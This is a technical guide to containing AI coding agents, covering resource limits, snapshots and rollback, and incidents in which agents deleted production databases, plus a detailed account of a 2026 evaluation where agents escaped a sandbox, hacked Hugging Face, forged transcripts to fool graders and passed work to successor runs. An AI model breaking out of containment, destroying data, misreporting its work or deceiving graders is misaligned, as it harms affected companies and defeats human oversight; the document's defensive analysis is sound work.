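| Memory | Slow the tests at 5 GiB, kill them at 6 GiB | The highest peaks that Zheng and colleagues measured were about 4 GB |
| Processors | 4 cores, no GPU | Tests can run in parallel |
| Processes | 500 | Stops a program that endlessly copies itself |
| Disk | 20 GiB, with a cap on traffic | Room for the repository and its packages |
| Wall-clock time | 1 hour | Runs in *AgentCgroup* averaged 6 to 11 minutes |
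| Tokens | 5 million | AISI's estimate for about an hour of human work is in the millions |
| Spending | $5 | A second safeguard if the model is expensive |
| Tool calls | 300 | Ends a repair that is going in circles |
| Package mirror | 1,000 requests and 2 GiB of downloads | Room for a large installation |
| Sub-agents | 2, which can't start others | They share the repair's budget |

Most of these numbers are estimates. The team should rerun a few dozen past repairs with generous limits, record what they use, and set each limit well above the most that any legitimate run needed. Terminal-Bench's maintainers calibrated version 4.0 in a similar way.

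A 64 GiB host can guarantee 6 GiB to each of ten simultaneous repairs and keep 4 GiB for itself, so a company that needs no more than ten at a time doesn't have to overcommit memory. The host enforces the limits on the microVM as a whole. Inside the microVM, the tests should have their own control group, so that running out of memory ends the tests and not the repair.

For the whole fleet, the company might allow ten repairs at once, 200 repairs a day and $300 of spending a day. Without the daily spending limit, 200 repairs would cost $1,000 if each reached its own spending limit.

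The runtime should also stop the agent if it runs the same test command ten times without changing a file. When a repair reaches its time, token or spending limit, the system should freeze the microVM, save the proposed change and the logs, and ask the developer whether to continue. She can raise the limit once. The agent can ask for a higher limit, but it must not be able to change the limit.

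## Making the agent's actions reversible

The test-repairing agent can do damage in seconds without exceeding any of its limits. It might delete the wrong folder or empty a table that the tests need. A builder can't prevent every such mistake, but can make most of them easy to reverse.

### Reset, rollback, undo and compensation

A reset discards the sandbox and starts again from a clean image. This removes everything that ran inside, including programs nobody noticed. It also removes the agent's useful work and the evidence of what went wrong, unless the operators copy them out first.

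A rollback returns a running sandbox to an earlier snapshot, so the agent keeps the work it did before that point. A rollback doesn't remove a problem that began before the snapshot, so operators who discover a malicious package two hours after it was installed need a snapshot from before the installation.

Undoing a single action leaves the later ones in place. For example, Git can reverse one saved change to the code and keep the rest. This works badly when later changes depend on the one being reversed, such as when the agent adds a function and then calls it from five other files.

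Compensation is a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund for a payment. It doesn't restore the earlier state. The customer's bank statement shows both transactions, and she may have gone without the money for a week.

### Saving files, memory and databases

Copying every file before each risky step allows the files to be restored, but takes longer the more files there are. Copy-on-write avoids most of this copying. The system keeps the original files read-only, stores any changes in a separate layer, and presents the two to programs as one file system. Discarding the layer restores the original files, however many the agent changed. Containers normally work this way, with a read-only image below and a writable layer on top.

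A virtual machine snapshot can also save the memory and the processor's state, so that programs continue from exactly where they were. The system must save the disk at the same moment. Saving all the memory is slow. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites about 4 seconds per GiB from the sandbox provider E2B. At that rate, saving the full 6 GiB of memory in the coding agent's microVM would take about 24 seconds.

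A database transaction groups several changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. Until the program commits the transaction, the database can discard the changes, and other users normally can't see them. After the commit, restoring the old data requires a backup or a further change.

### Restoring files and processes together

Some agent systems roll back with Git, which restores files but not running programs. Suppose the coding agent keeps a Python session open between commands, installs a newer version of a library and loads it. If the operators restore only the files, the disk has the old version while the session still has the new one in memory. A test could then pass in that session but fail elsewhere. Restoring only the memory causes the opposite problem, because the program then works with files that have changed since the system saved its memory.

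The conversation with the model also has to match the restored state. The coding agent's loop runs outside the microVM, so rolling back the microVM leaves the message list unchanged. The list still records the successful installation of a package that is no longer there. The runtime should either cut the list back to the same point or add a message describing what the rollback removed. Adding a message is often better, because the agent can then avoid repeating the mistake.

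### DeltaBox

An agent that searches for a solution rolls back much more often than one that only recovers from mistakes, because it tries one repair, returns to an earlier point and tries another. In Dong and colleagues' test searches, the agent needed about 26 snapshots and 28 rollbacks on average. Only about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data changed between steps on average, so DeltaBox saves only the changes.

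DeltaBox takes a snapshot when the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model. To save the files, it makes the current writable layer read-only and adds an empty layer above it. To save the memory, it makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The original and the duplicate share memory until one of them changes part of it, so making the duplicate requires little copying. DeltaBox also writes the process's memory to disk in the background, in case it later has to remove the duplicate to free space.

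To roll back, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches to the earlier file layers and starts a new process from the frozen duplicate. The new process receives no commands until both its files and its memory are in place.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Files | Running processes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate Git working copy | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Yes | No |
| Saving a Docker container as an image, then restarting | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
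| Firecracker memory snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | Need a separate disk snapshot | Yes |
| E2B, saving only changes to the virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows give general ranges from the paper, while Dong and colleagues measured E2B and DeltaBox on the same searches. When DeltaBox had already removed the frozen duplicate, restoring from disk took about 0.009 seconds. Snapshots and rollbacks added 1–2% to the total time with DeltaBox and 64–86% with E2B in a replay of 12 recorded searches.

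The gain matters much less to an agent that rolls back once a day. But a fast rollback is also useful for cleaning up after tests. DeltaBox can take a snapshot before a test run, record the result and roll back, so that temporary files and altered data don't affect the next run.

DeltaBox is fast partly because it restores only part of a virtual machine. A rollback doesn't change the machine's kernel, its network proxy or any files outside the managed repository, so a package the agent installed outside the repository would survive, as would malicious code that had taken over the kernel. DeltaBox works well for reversing an agent's mistakes, but after a suspected attack the operators should discard the whole virtual machine.

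### A transaction around every command

In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) applies the idea of a database transaction to shell commands. A policy program lets commands on a safe list run immediately and blocks those on a destructive list. Before any other command runs, the sandbox copies the whole workspace. After the command runs, the sandbox checks its exit code, which is normally zero if the command succeeded. If the code is zero, the sandbox keeps the changes and deletes the copy. Otherwise, it restores the copy.

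The prototype handled all 20 attempts correctly in each of four categories: safe commands, blocked commands, failed changes and valid changes. But a rollback that fails as often as one time in seven could still succeed 20 times in a row by luck.

Installing a package took 6.51 seconds in the sandbox and 4.69 seconds without it. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but these times imply about 39%. Copying a 250 MB workspace took most of the extra 1.8 seconds. At the same speed, a 5 GB workspace would add over half a minute to every command that might change something.

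The exit code is a poor test of whether a change was good. A command that deletes the wrong folder usually reports success, so the sandbox would keep the deletion and discard the snapshot that holds the only remaining copy. When a test fails, the test suite usually reports failure, so the sandbox would undo the run and delete any report the suite had written. A better approach for the coding agent would be to keep the snapshots until someone has reviewed the finished repair.

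### What a snapshot can't undo

A snapshot restores the state inside the sandbox. It can't recall an email, return a payment, undo a source code leak or reverse a change in another company's system. DeltaBox repeats requests that are safe to repeat, such as package downloads. For changes to a remote database, Dong and colleagues say that either the remote service has to cooperate or the system has to delay or offset the change.

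Fault-tolerance researchers call this the output commit problem, and it arises in systems that recover from crashes by returning to a saved state. A cash machine can restore its memory after a crash, but it can't take back the banknotes it has paid out. Before paying, it has to save enough information that recovery never returns it to a state from before the payment. Airlock solves a version of this problem for logs by holding each encrypted connection until the ledger has stored that connection's record.

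Agents make the problem harder because their operators may want to roll back an action that was itself wrong. Crash recovery assumes that a payment was correct and only ensures that the machine doesn't lose track of it. Saving a record first doesn't help when the action is wrong, so the system has to hold the output until a person or a program has checked it.

Rollback can also cause duplicate actions. If the system restores an agent's memory and conversation to a point before the agent sent an email, the agent may send the email again. The program that sends email should therefore keep its own record of sent messages outside the sandbox and block any repeats.

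### Sagas

Some tasks can't wait for a check at the end, because each step needs the result of the one before. Database researchers developed the saga for long tasks of this kind. A saga divides the task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Each step Tᵢ that may need reversing has a compensating action Cᵢ. If step Tₖ fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order, from Cₖ₋₁ back to C₁.

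Yan proposes this for agents that use outside services. If an agent starts a server on Amazon's cloud and a later check fails, the system must restore local files and also tell Amazon to shut the server down. His prototype doesn't do this yet.

The list of compensating actions has to be stored outside the sandbox, because a rollback could erase the only record of a server the agent created. The system should write each entry before it takes the step, so that a crash right after the step doesn't leave it unrecorded. It also needs credentials for the compensating actions that still work after the agent's token has expired. If a compensating action fails, the system has to retry it or alert a person.

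Other programs and people can see the results of a saga's steps before the saga finishes. Another program may use a new server before the system shuts it down, or a customer may act on a booking that the system is about to cancel. Steps with no good compensating action should therefore come last, so that no later failure can force the system to reverse them.

### Holding outward effects

If the agent can continue without an outward effect, the builder should hold that effect until it has been checked. If an effect can't wait, the system can let it through when a compensating action would offset most of the harm. Any other effect should require a person's approval or be banned.

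| Outward effect | What can offset it | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloading a package | Nothing needed, since a repeat does no harm | Allow |
| Starting a cloud server | Shutting it down, though the bill remains | Allow, after recording how to shut it down |
| Sending an email | A correction, which may arrive too late | Hold until the end of the task, then check |
| Making a payment | A refund, if the recipient cooperates | Require approval |
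| Deleting live data | A backup that the agent can't reach | Require approval and delay the deletion |
| Sending a secret to a stranger | A new key, but nothing for leaked code | Block |

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) applies a similar rule to an agent that responds to intrusions. The system carries out reversible actions automatically but requires a person's approval for irreversible ones. For each action it proposes, the agent must also write a script that staff can run with one click to reverse it. The paper measures the system's accuracy and speed, but not whether these scripts work.

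Classifying actions as reversible or irreversible is harder than it looks. Vallabhaneni and colleagues class ending a user's session as reversible, but the user might lose unsaved work. They class disconnecting a machine as irreversible, even though staff can usually reconnect it. Actions should be judged by how much harm remains after they are reversed, which depends on the circumstances.

Approval is also less reliable for commands whose effects are hard to see. Prisma's database tools refuse the most destructive commands from an agent until a person consents. But Madden (2026), writing for the company in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that tools are the real source of these failures and that a better warning isn't enough. An approval request should at least name the system the command will affect and list what it will delete.

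### Agents that deleted production data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a freeze on changes to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he writes that it claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

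Replit's saved versions had survived, and what the agent said about them was false. Operators should check for themselves what they can recover. Replit has since begun automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a development database can't delete the production one.

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the tool to misidentify which systems were real. Grigorev asked Claude to remove some duplicates, and BestHub reports that he approved Claude's proposal to run Terraform's destroy command. The command deleted the live systems of his online course platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

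Grigorev (alexeyondata) says in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the automated snapshots disappeared along with the database. Amazon still had a snapshot that its customers couldn't see, and restored the database in about 24 hours. A person had approved the command, but he misunderstood what it would delete.

The software company PocketOS had a similar escape. Its agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was trying to fix a login problem in a test environment when it found a token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, in a file. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held live data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

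According to Railway's explanation, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the token had access to everything in the customer's account. Deletions through Railway's website had a 48-hour grace period, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted immediately and made the backups appear gone as well. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that PocketOS's founder said the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old.

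Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, although Railway had first indicated that it couldn't restore anything. Deletions through the programming interface now have the same 48-hour delay, and the backups have their own delay.

Relying on this kind of rescue would be a mistake. A Railway customer lost a volume 11 days before PocketOS did, and an employee told them on the company's help forum, in *Postgress volume lost*, that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Another customer had deleted data with a command inside the database. According to a reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the PocketOS rescue used a safeguard against deleting volumes, and this case was different.

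Other recoveries have been partial. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only some of the data. A Swedish television production lost the finished edit of a whole season when its backup system also failed. Sources told a newspaper that an AI agent had deleted the files, but Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that the broadcaster blames human factors. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again.

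These cases are not a representative sample, since a dramatic loss is more likely to make the news than a quiet recovery. The security company Cyera studied a larger collection of public reports. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* reports third-hand that Cyera found 344 incidents at companies, of which 137 caused real damage, including 65 through deleted data. Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344. But Cyera sells security products for AI, and the Grigorev case gives reason to doubt that confirmation would work so well.

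In both the Grigorev and PocketOS incidents, a single command deleted the live data and the backups the customer could see. The provider's hidden copy survived because the customer's credentials couldn't delete it. A company can get the same protection by keeping backups in a separate account, under credentials that no agent can access and no developer keeps on a laptop, and by setting a minimum period before anyone can delete them. It should also practise restoring them, because a backup system can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed.

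### One repair, four actions

Suppose the coding agent edits three source files, deletes a column from a test database inside the microVM, installs a newer version of a library and emails the code's owner that the fault is fixed. The firewall blocks email from the microVM, so the agent sends the message with a tool that the runtime operates outside the microVM. A reviewer then finds that the repair is wrong.

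| Method | Source files | Test database | Library | Email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git | Restores files it tracks | No effect if the data is outside the repository | Usually no effect | No effect |
| Database transaction | No effect | Restores the column if the agent hasn't committed | No effect | No effect |
| Snapshot of all files | Restores them | Restores the data, but the database program must restart | Restores the old version, but open sessions may still use the new one | No effect |
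| Snapshot of disk and memory | Restores them | Restores it | Restores the old version, including in open sessions | No effect |
| Reset | Returns to the original repository | Recreates the original test data | Returns to the image's version | No effect |
| Compensation | A second edit | Adds the column again, but needs a copy of its data | Reinstalls the old version, but may leave other changes | A correction |

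A reset is the best default for this agent, because the original repository is safe on the company's server and a new microVM starts quickly. The team should take a snapshot of the disk and memory before the first package installation, and again before any later step that would be slow to repeat. At E2B's speed, taking a snapshot before each of the 300 permitted tool calls would add about five minutes to a repair, which is tolerable but rarely justified.

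The test database should contain invented data and run inside the microVM. Restoring it before each test run prevents one attempt from affecting the next. The email tool should queue messages, and the runtime should send them only after the developer accepts the repair. In this example, the reviewer rejects the repair, so the runtime deletes the unsent email and nobody needs a correction.

If the team suspects that the library is malicious, it should save the logs, discard the microVM with all its snapshots and revoke the run's token, because a reset wouldn't stop someone from using a stolen token. The agent has no credentials for production or the backups, so a mistaken command or malicious package inside the microVM can't delete either.

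## How OpenAI's evaluation sandbox failed in 2026

OpenAI's research sandbox had some form of all four properties. Each run had its own container, a security tool monitored the network, agents had budgets, and staff could rebuild a damaged server. Even so, in July 2026, agents being tested there broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the public record comes from two OpenAI publications, a technical report released in August and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

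### From a note to an intrusion

Many of the runs had no direct internet access. Agents installed software through JFrog's Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research environment. The server could fetch packages from the internet, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another container might have the file and saved a note on the package server asking for it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own, so the server became a message board. By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and other agents accessing the internet without permission.

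The next stage involved ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. On June 26, agents in this evaluation used another flaw to gain administrator access to the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the evaluation and its message board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

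Late on July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Staff investigated, found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the server, which erased the message board, and blocked the flaw they knew about. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7.

Early on July 8, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. Later that day they started a new message board by creating folders whose names were the messages. On July 9 they took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others.

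The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents exploited flaws in how the site processed datasets, first to read its internal credentials and then to run commands on its servers. They ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

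On July 19, agents took control of a research cluster at OpenAI itself. An alert about unusual account activity finally led staff to begin shutting down the evaluation. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, recognised the connection and told Hugging Face. Staff also deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 areas of the package server that agents had used for messages, and cut the research sandboxes off from the network.

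### The independent review

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

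Within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Most of them apparently hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool this grader, rather than answers to their tasks. OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

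An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the grader and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues didn't inspect these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

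Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. The researchers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to do so.

The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and the researchers can't rule out that some of them were deceptive. OpenAI could also redact the published review, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text.

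### Separate containers around a shared server

Isolation first failed in May because the shared login let agents in separate containers write to the package server without exploiting a software flaw. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs in July, but the rebuilt server let agents create folders without logging in.

The block on direct internet access worked better. On July 9, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through the package server, which had its own connection. OpenAI also gave some runs a web cache for looking up online material. In May, agents sent write requests through it and created a repository on Hugging Face.

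CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what the agent may do once it has access. OpenAI had mostly controlled whether the agent could reach resources.

### Warnings that didn't stop the evaluation

OpenAI staff first saw the message board more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the June 27 alert came two weeks before it. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July crash didn't know about the board or realise how much it mattered. The staff on call in June knew that agents were using the board to move through the network. They could have stopped the evaluation but judged that they didn't need to.

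Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, but OpenAI did not recognise its part in the attack until July 20. That nine-day delay was far too long, because the agents went from controlling one server process to administering several clusters in under 13 hours.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI has since studied these agents closely and used what it learned to improve its detection, and someone would still have had to act on the alert.

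The agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command and its output while a different command ran, because they believed the grader would read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set up the deception remained visible. OpenAI, however, says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the researchers received, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

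The takeover of OpenAI's cluster threatened the company's security monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

### Limits on each run, but not on the group

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It found that agents set to higher reasoning effort, which lets a model think for longer, were more likely to find and use the message board.

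Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to keep searching. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A task from this group was therefore almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. ExploitGym estimates that a larger share, 30–40%, cannot be solved through the intended flaw. The two figures may differ because an agent can sometimes get the right flag another way.

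A lower limit on these tasks would probably have prevented much of the searching with little loss of correct answers. But the agents had found ways around the limits on individual runs. One agent with little budget left passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent assigned work to others, including some of the research on tampering with transcripts. Some agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, since they had little to lose. Others left scripts in their containers to report on the grader after their runs ended.

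Ending many runs at once was more effective. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped, including those that had been coordinating the attack, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed these runs. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so this can't have been a deliberate response to it.

The package server also needed its own limits. Capping requests from each run and from the whole evaluation could have prevented the crash on July 4. However, the crash led staff to discover that agents had taken over the server, so reaching either cap should also trigger an alert.

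### What the clean-up couldn't remove

Rebuilding the package server removed the message board and the agents' administrator account. Less than two days after the new server came online, agents were using it to reach the internet again.

The rebuild did not change what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the internal research model while the earlier message board and internet route existed. It later reviewed that training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for breaking into parts of their environment, which made them more likely to do it again. OpenAI could erase the agents' notes in a day, but undoing the training would have required returning to an earlier version of the model or retraining it.

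Resetting a container didn't erase everything either, because agents had begun to keep copies of their notes on the message board.

On July 13, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign administrator tokens. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read, and used it to become administrators again. The clean-up on July 5 probably hadn't missed this material, since the key was stolen eight days later. OpenAI hadn't noticed the theft, so it had no reason to replace the key or search the cache for copies.

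Nor could any reset take back the private data that agents had copied from Hugging Face into public repositories.

### What rests on OpenAI's word

Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion independently. Wijk and colleagues saw extensive records from July 7 to July 13 but almost no earlier data. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI is the source for the account of the notes in May, the missed warnings, the takeover on July 19 and the figures on unsolved tasks. It says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

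OpenAI's admissions about missed warnings are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but its claims about how well its current safeguards would have worked deserve more caution. OpenAI may also have left things out. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that in a similar incident earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and the company didn't disclose it until Reuters had reported it.

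### The case that the sandbox was badly built

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* argues that poorly built sandboxes are easy to escape and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. The article, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, applies the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public scheme that rates seven layers of a sandbox from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox). Based on OpenAI's early disclosures, it rates the network boundary 2 and credential handling 0 or 1, and leaves several other layers unscored because there was too little information.

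The article wrongly places the package server inside the sandbox, but the details OpenAI released later mostly strengthen its argument. Runs shared a login, and the server could connect to arbitrary addresses and accepted messages from agents that hadn't logged in. OpenAI's strongest monitors weren't running, and staff let the evaluation continue after an alert. Security engineers already knew how to fix each of these problems.

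In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) is similarly critical of the security team. He calls the July rebuild a "band-aid" and points out that the team didn't patch a weeks-old flaw in the server's Linux kernel. On July 19, agents used a published kernel flaw to escape a container on the package server's machine. Ordinary maintenance might have prevented the escape.

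### The case that capable agents will get through

Better settings can't fix a flaw that nobody knows about. Between June 26 and July 13, OpenAI's agents exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in the package server, a commercial product. They then found other unknown flaws at Hugging Face, whose systems were already in use on the public internet. Nobody had told the agents to escape. When OpenAI blocked one route, the agents found another within days, and they could share each discovery with hundreds of other agents.

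OpenAI concludes that builders should never rely on a single control, and that even a well-configured environment will develop gaps as people change it. Trail of Bits' virtual machine test supports this, since GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped again after an update. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses the test's conclusion about virtual machines.

Green adds that agents can influence one another without breaking any boundary. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package cache that changed what other agents did. He argues that personal agents could spread a malicious instruction in the same way through email or shared documents, like a computer worm. He also thinks the known incidents may be only a small part of the problem, because outside investigators keep finding more agent activity on public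 websites.

This interpretation suits OpenAI, since it makes the failure look less careless. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, removed its safeguards and given it a hacking test with impossible tasks. In a follow-up test, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary products could reduce attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

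Poor configuration probably explains most of the damage, because staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The July rebuild is still good evidence against relying on patches. OpenAI blocked the known flaw but kept a complicated, internet-connected server that agents could write to. A simpler, read-only mirror with access to only a few registries would have left much less to attack. The agents never faced such a mirror, so the incident doesn't prove that every boundary would have failed.

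### OpenAI's changes and the September event

OpenAI removed the package server from its research sandboxes and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. Besides the second layer of network controls, it is adding sensors on host machines and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It also trains models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

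Monitors must now read the written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. For the most serious alerts, responders must then pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They no longer need proof of harm to stop a run, a change that might have altered the decision on June 27.

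Even this response could be too slow to prevent some harms. On July 11, Hugging Face's internal credentials appeared on the message board 26 minutes after an agent first extracted them. A pause an hour after the extraction would have been too late to stop the credentials from spreading, but it would have come about ten hours before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

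Less than a month after OpenAI described these changes, an agent got through its network controls again. Green reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, dates the event to September 20 and reports that the agent had got past a DNS filter during training. The proxy design by simedw turns DNS off inside the sandbox instead of filtering it.

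## How the four properties strengthen and hinder one another

When OpenAI's agent got past the DNS filter in September, the company's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Monitoring shortened the failure of isolation, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends several layers of protection for this reason. The properties can also hinder one another. Isolation can keep monitors out of the sandbox, and a reset that removes a malicious program also removes the evidence of it.

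### Isolation and monitoring

Isolation makes monitoring easier because it narrows what counts as normal. The test-repairing agent may connect only to the package mirror, so repeated attempts to reach any other address deserve attention. On a laptop with open internet access, the same attempts would be hard to spot among thousands of ordinary connections. A tight boundary also lets people supervise less closely. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container set-up for Claude Code so the agent can run unattended, without asking for approval at each step.

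Relaxing monitoring too much when isolation seems strong is risky. According to Campus Technology, OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on internal use of its models and on frontier reinforcement learning, where capable models could have access to tools, networks and sensitive systems. An evaluation with no direct internet access probably seemed safer, which may be why OpenAI ran its July evaluation without its misbehaviour monitors. Builders should decide what to monitor assuming that the boundary may fail.

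Claude Cowork shows the opposite problem, where the isolation boundary works but blocks monitoring. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their employees' computers, which monitors running programs and can stop those that behave like malware. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't see inside it. Cowork ran in a virtual machine, so the EDR software detected only a single hypervisor process and couldn't inspect the files or programs within.

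This is a problem even if Claude never misbehaves, because some companies have to show that they can monitor every work computer. To address this, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork, though it concedes that this is "not the same as live monitoring". If an administrator fetches the logs every hour, there is an average delay of half an hour before anyone can start looking for a harmful act, and fetching a log afterwards can't stop a program. Customers also have to trust the record that Anthropic's software keeps, whereas EDR software would give them an independent one.

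Anthropic gave up some isolation elsewhere in Cowork. Users can add local MCP servers, programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer. Anthropic originally ran these inside the virtual machine (VM), but they were harder to audit there and tended to break when the VM updated. Some also had to work with programs on the host. Anthropic moved them to the host and left administrators to decide which ones to allow. Companies can now examine them like any other installed software, but the VM no longer confines a malicious one.

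A better way to ease the conflict is to combine records made outside the boundary with a tracer inside it, as in the coding agent's set-up. For a product like Cowork, a live feed from the virtual machine to the company's own security software would remove much of the delay. The feed should carry records in one direction only, because the agent could use a two-way feed as another channel.

Monitors need isolation too. OpenAI's monitoring system includes an agent that investigates suspicious sessions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that this agent can write and run code, which it does in an isolated environment. This is sensible because the sessions the agent reads may contain instructions meant to mislead it.

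### Isolation and reversibility

A snapshot restores only the state inside the sandbox, so operators can undo more of an agent's work if more of it happens there. With a stand-in for a payment service, for example, the agent adds a row to a test database instead of making a real charge.

OpenAI now does something similar on a large scale. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web material that agents use instead of live sites. If an agent goes wrong there, OpenAI can discard the environment, and no outside website has changed. However, OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet, which implies that some evaluation does and can't be done this way.

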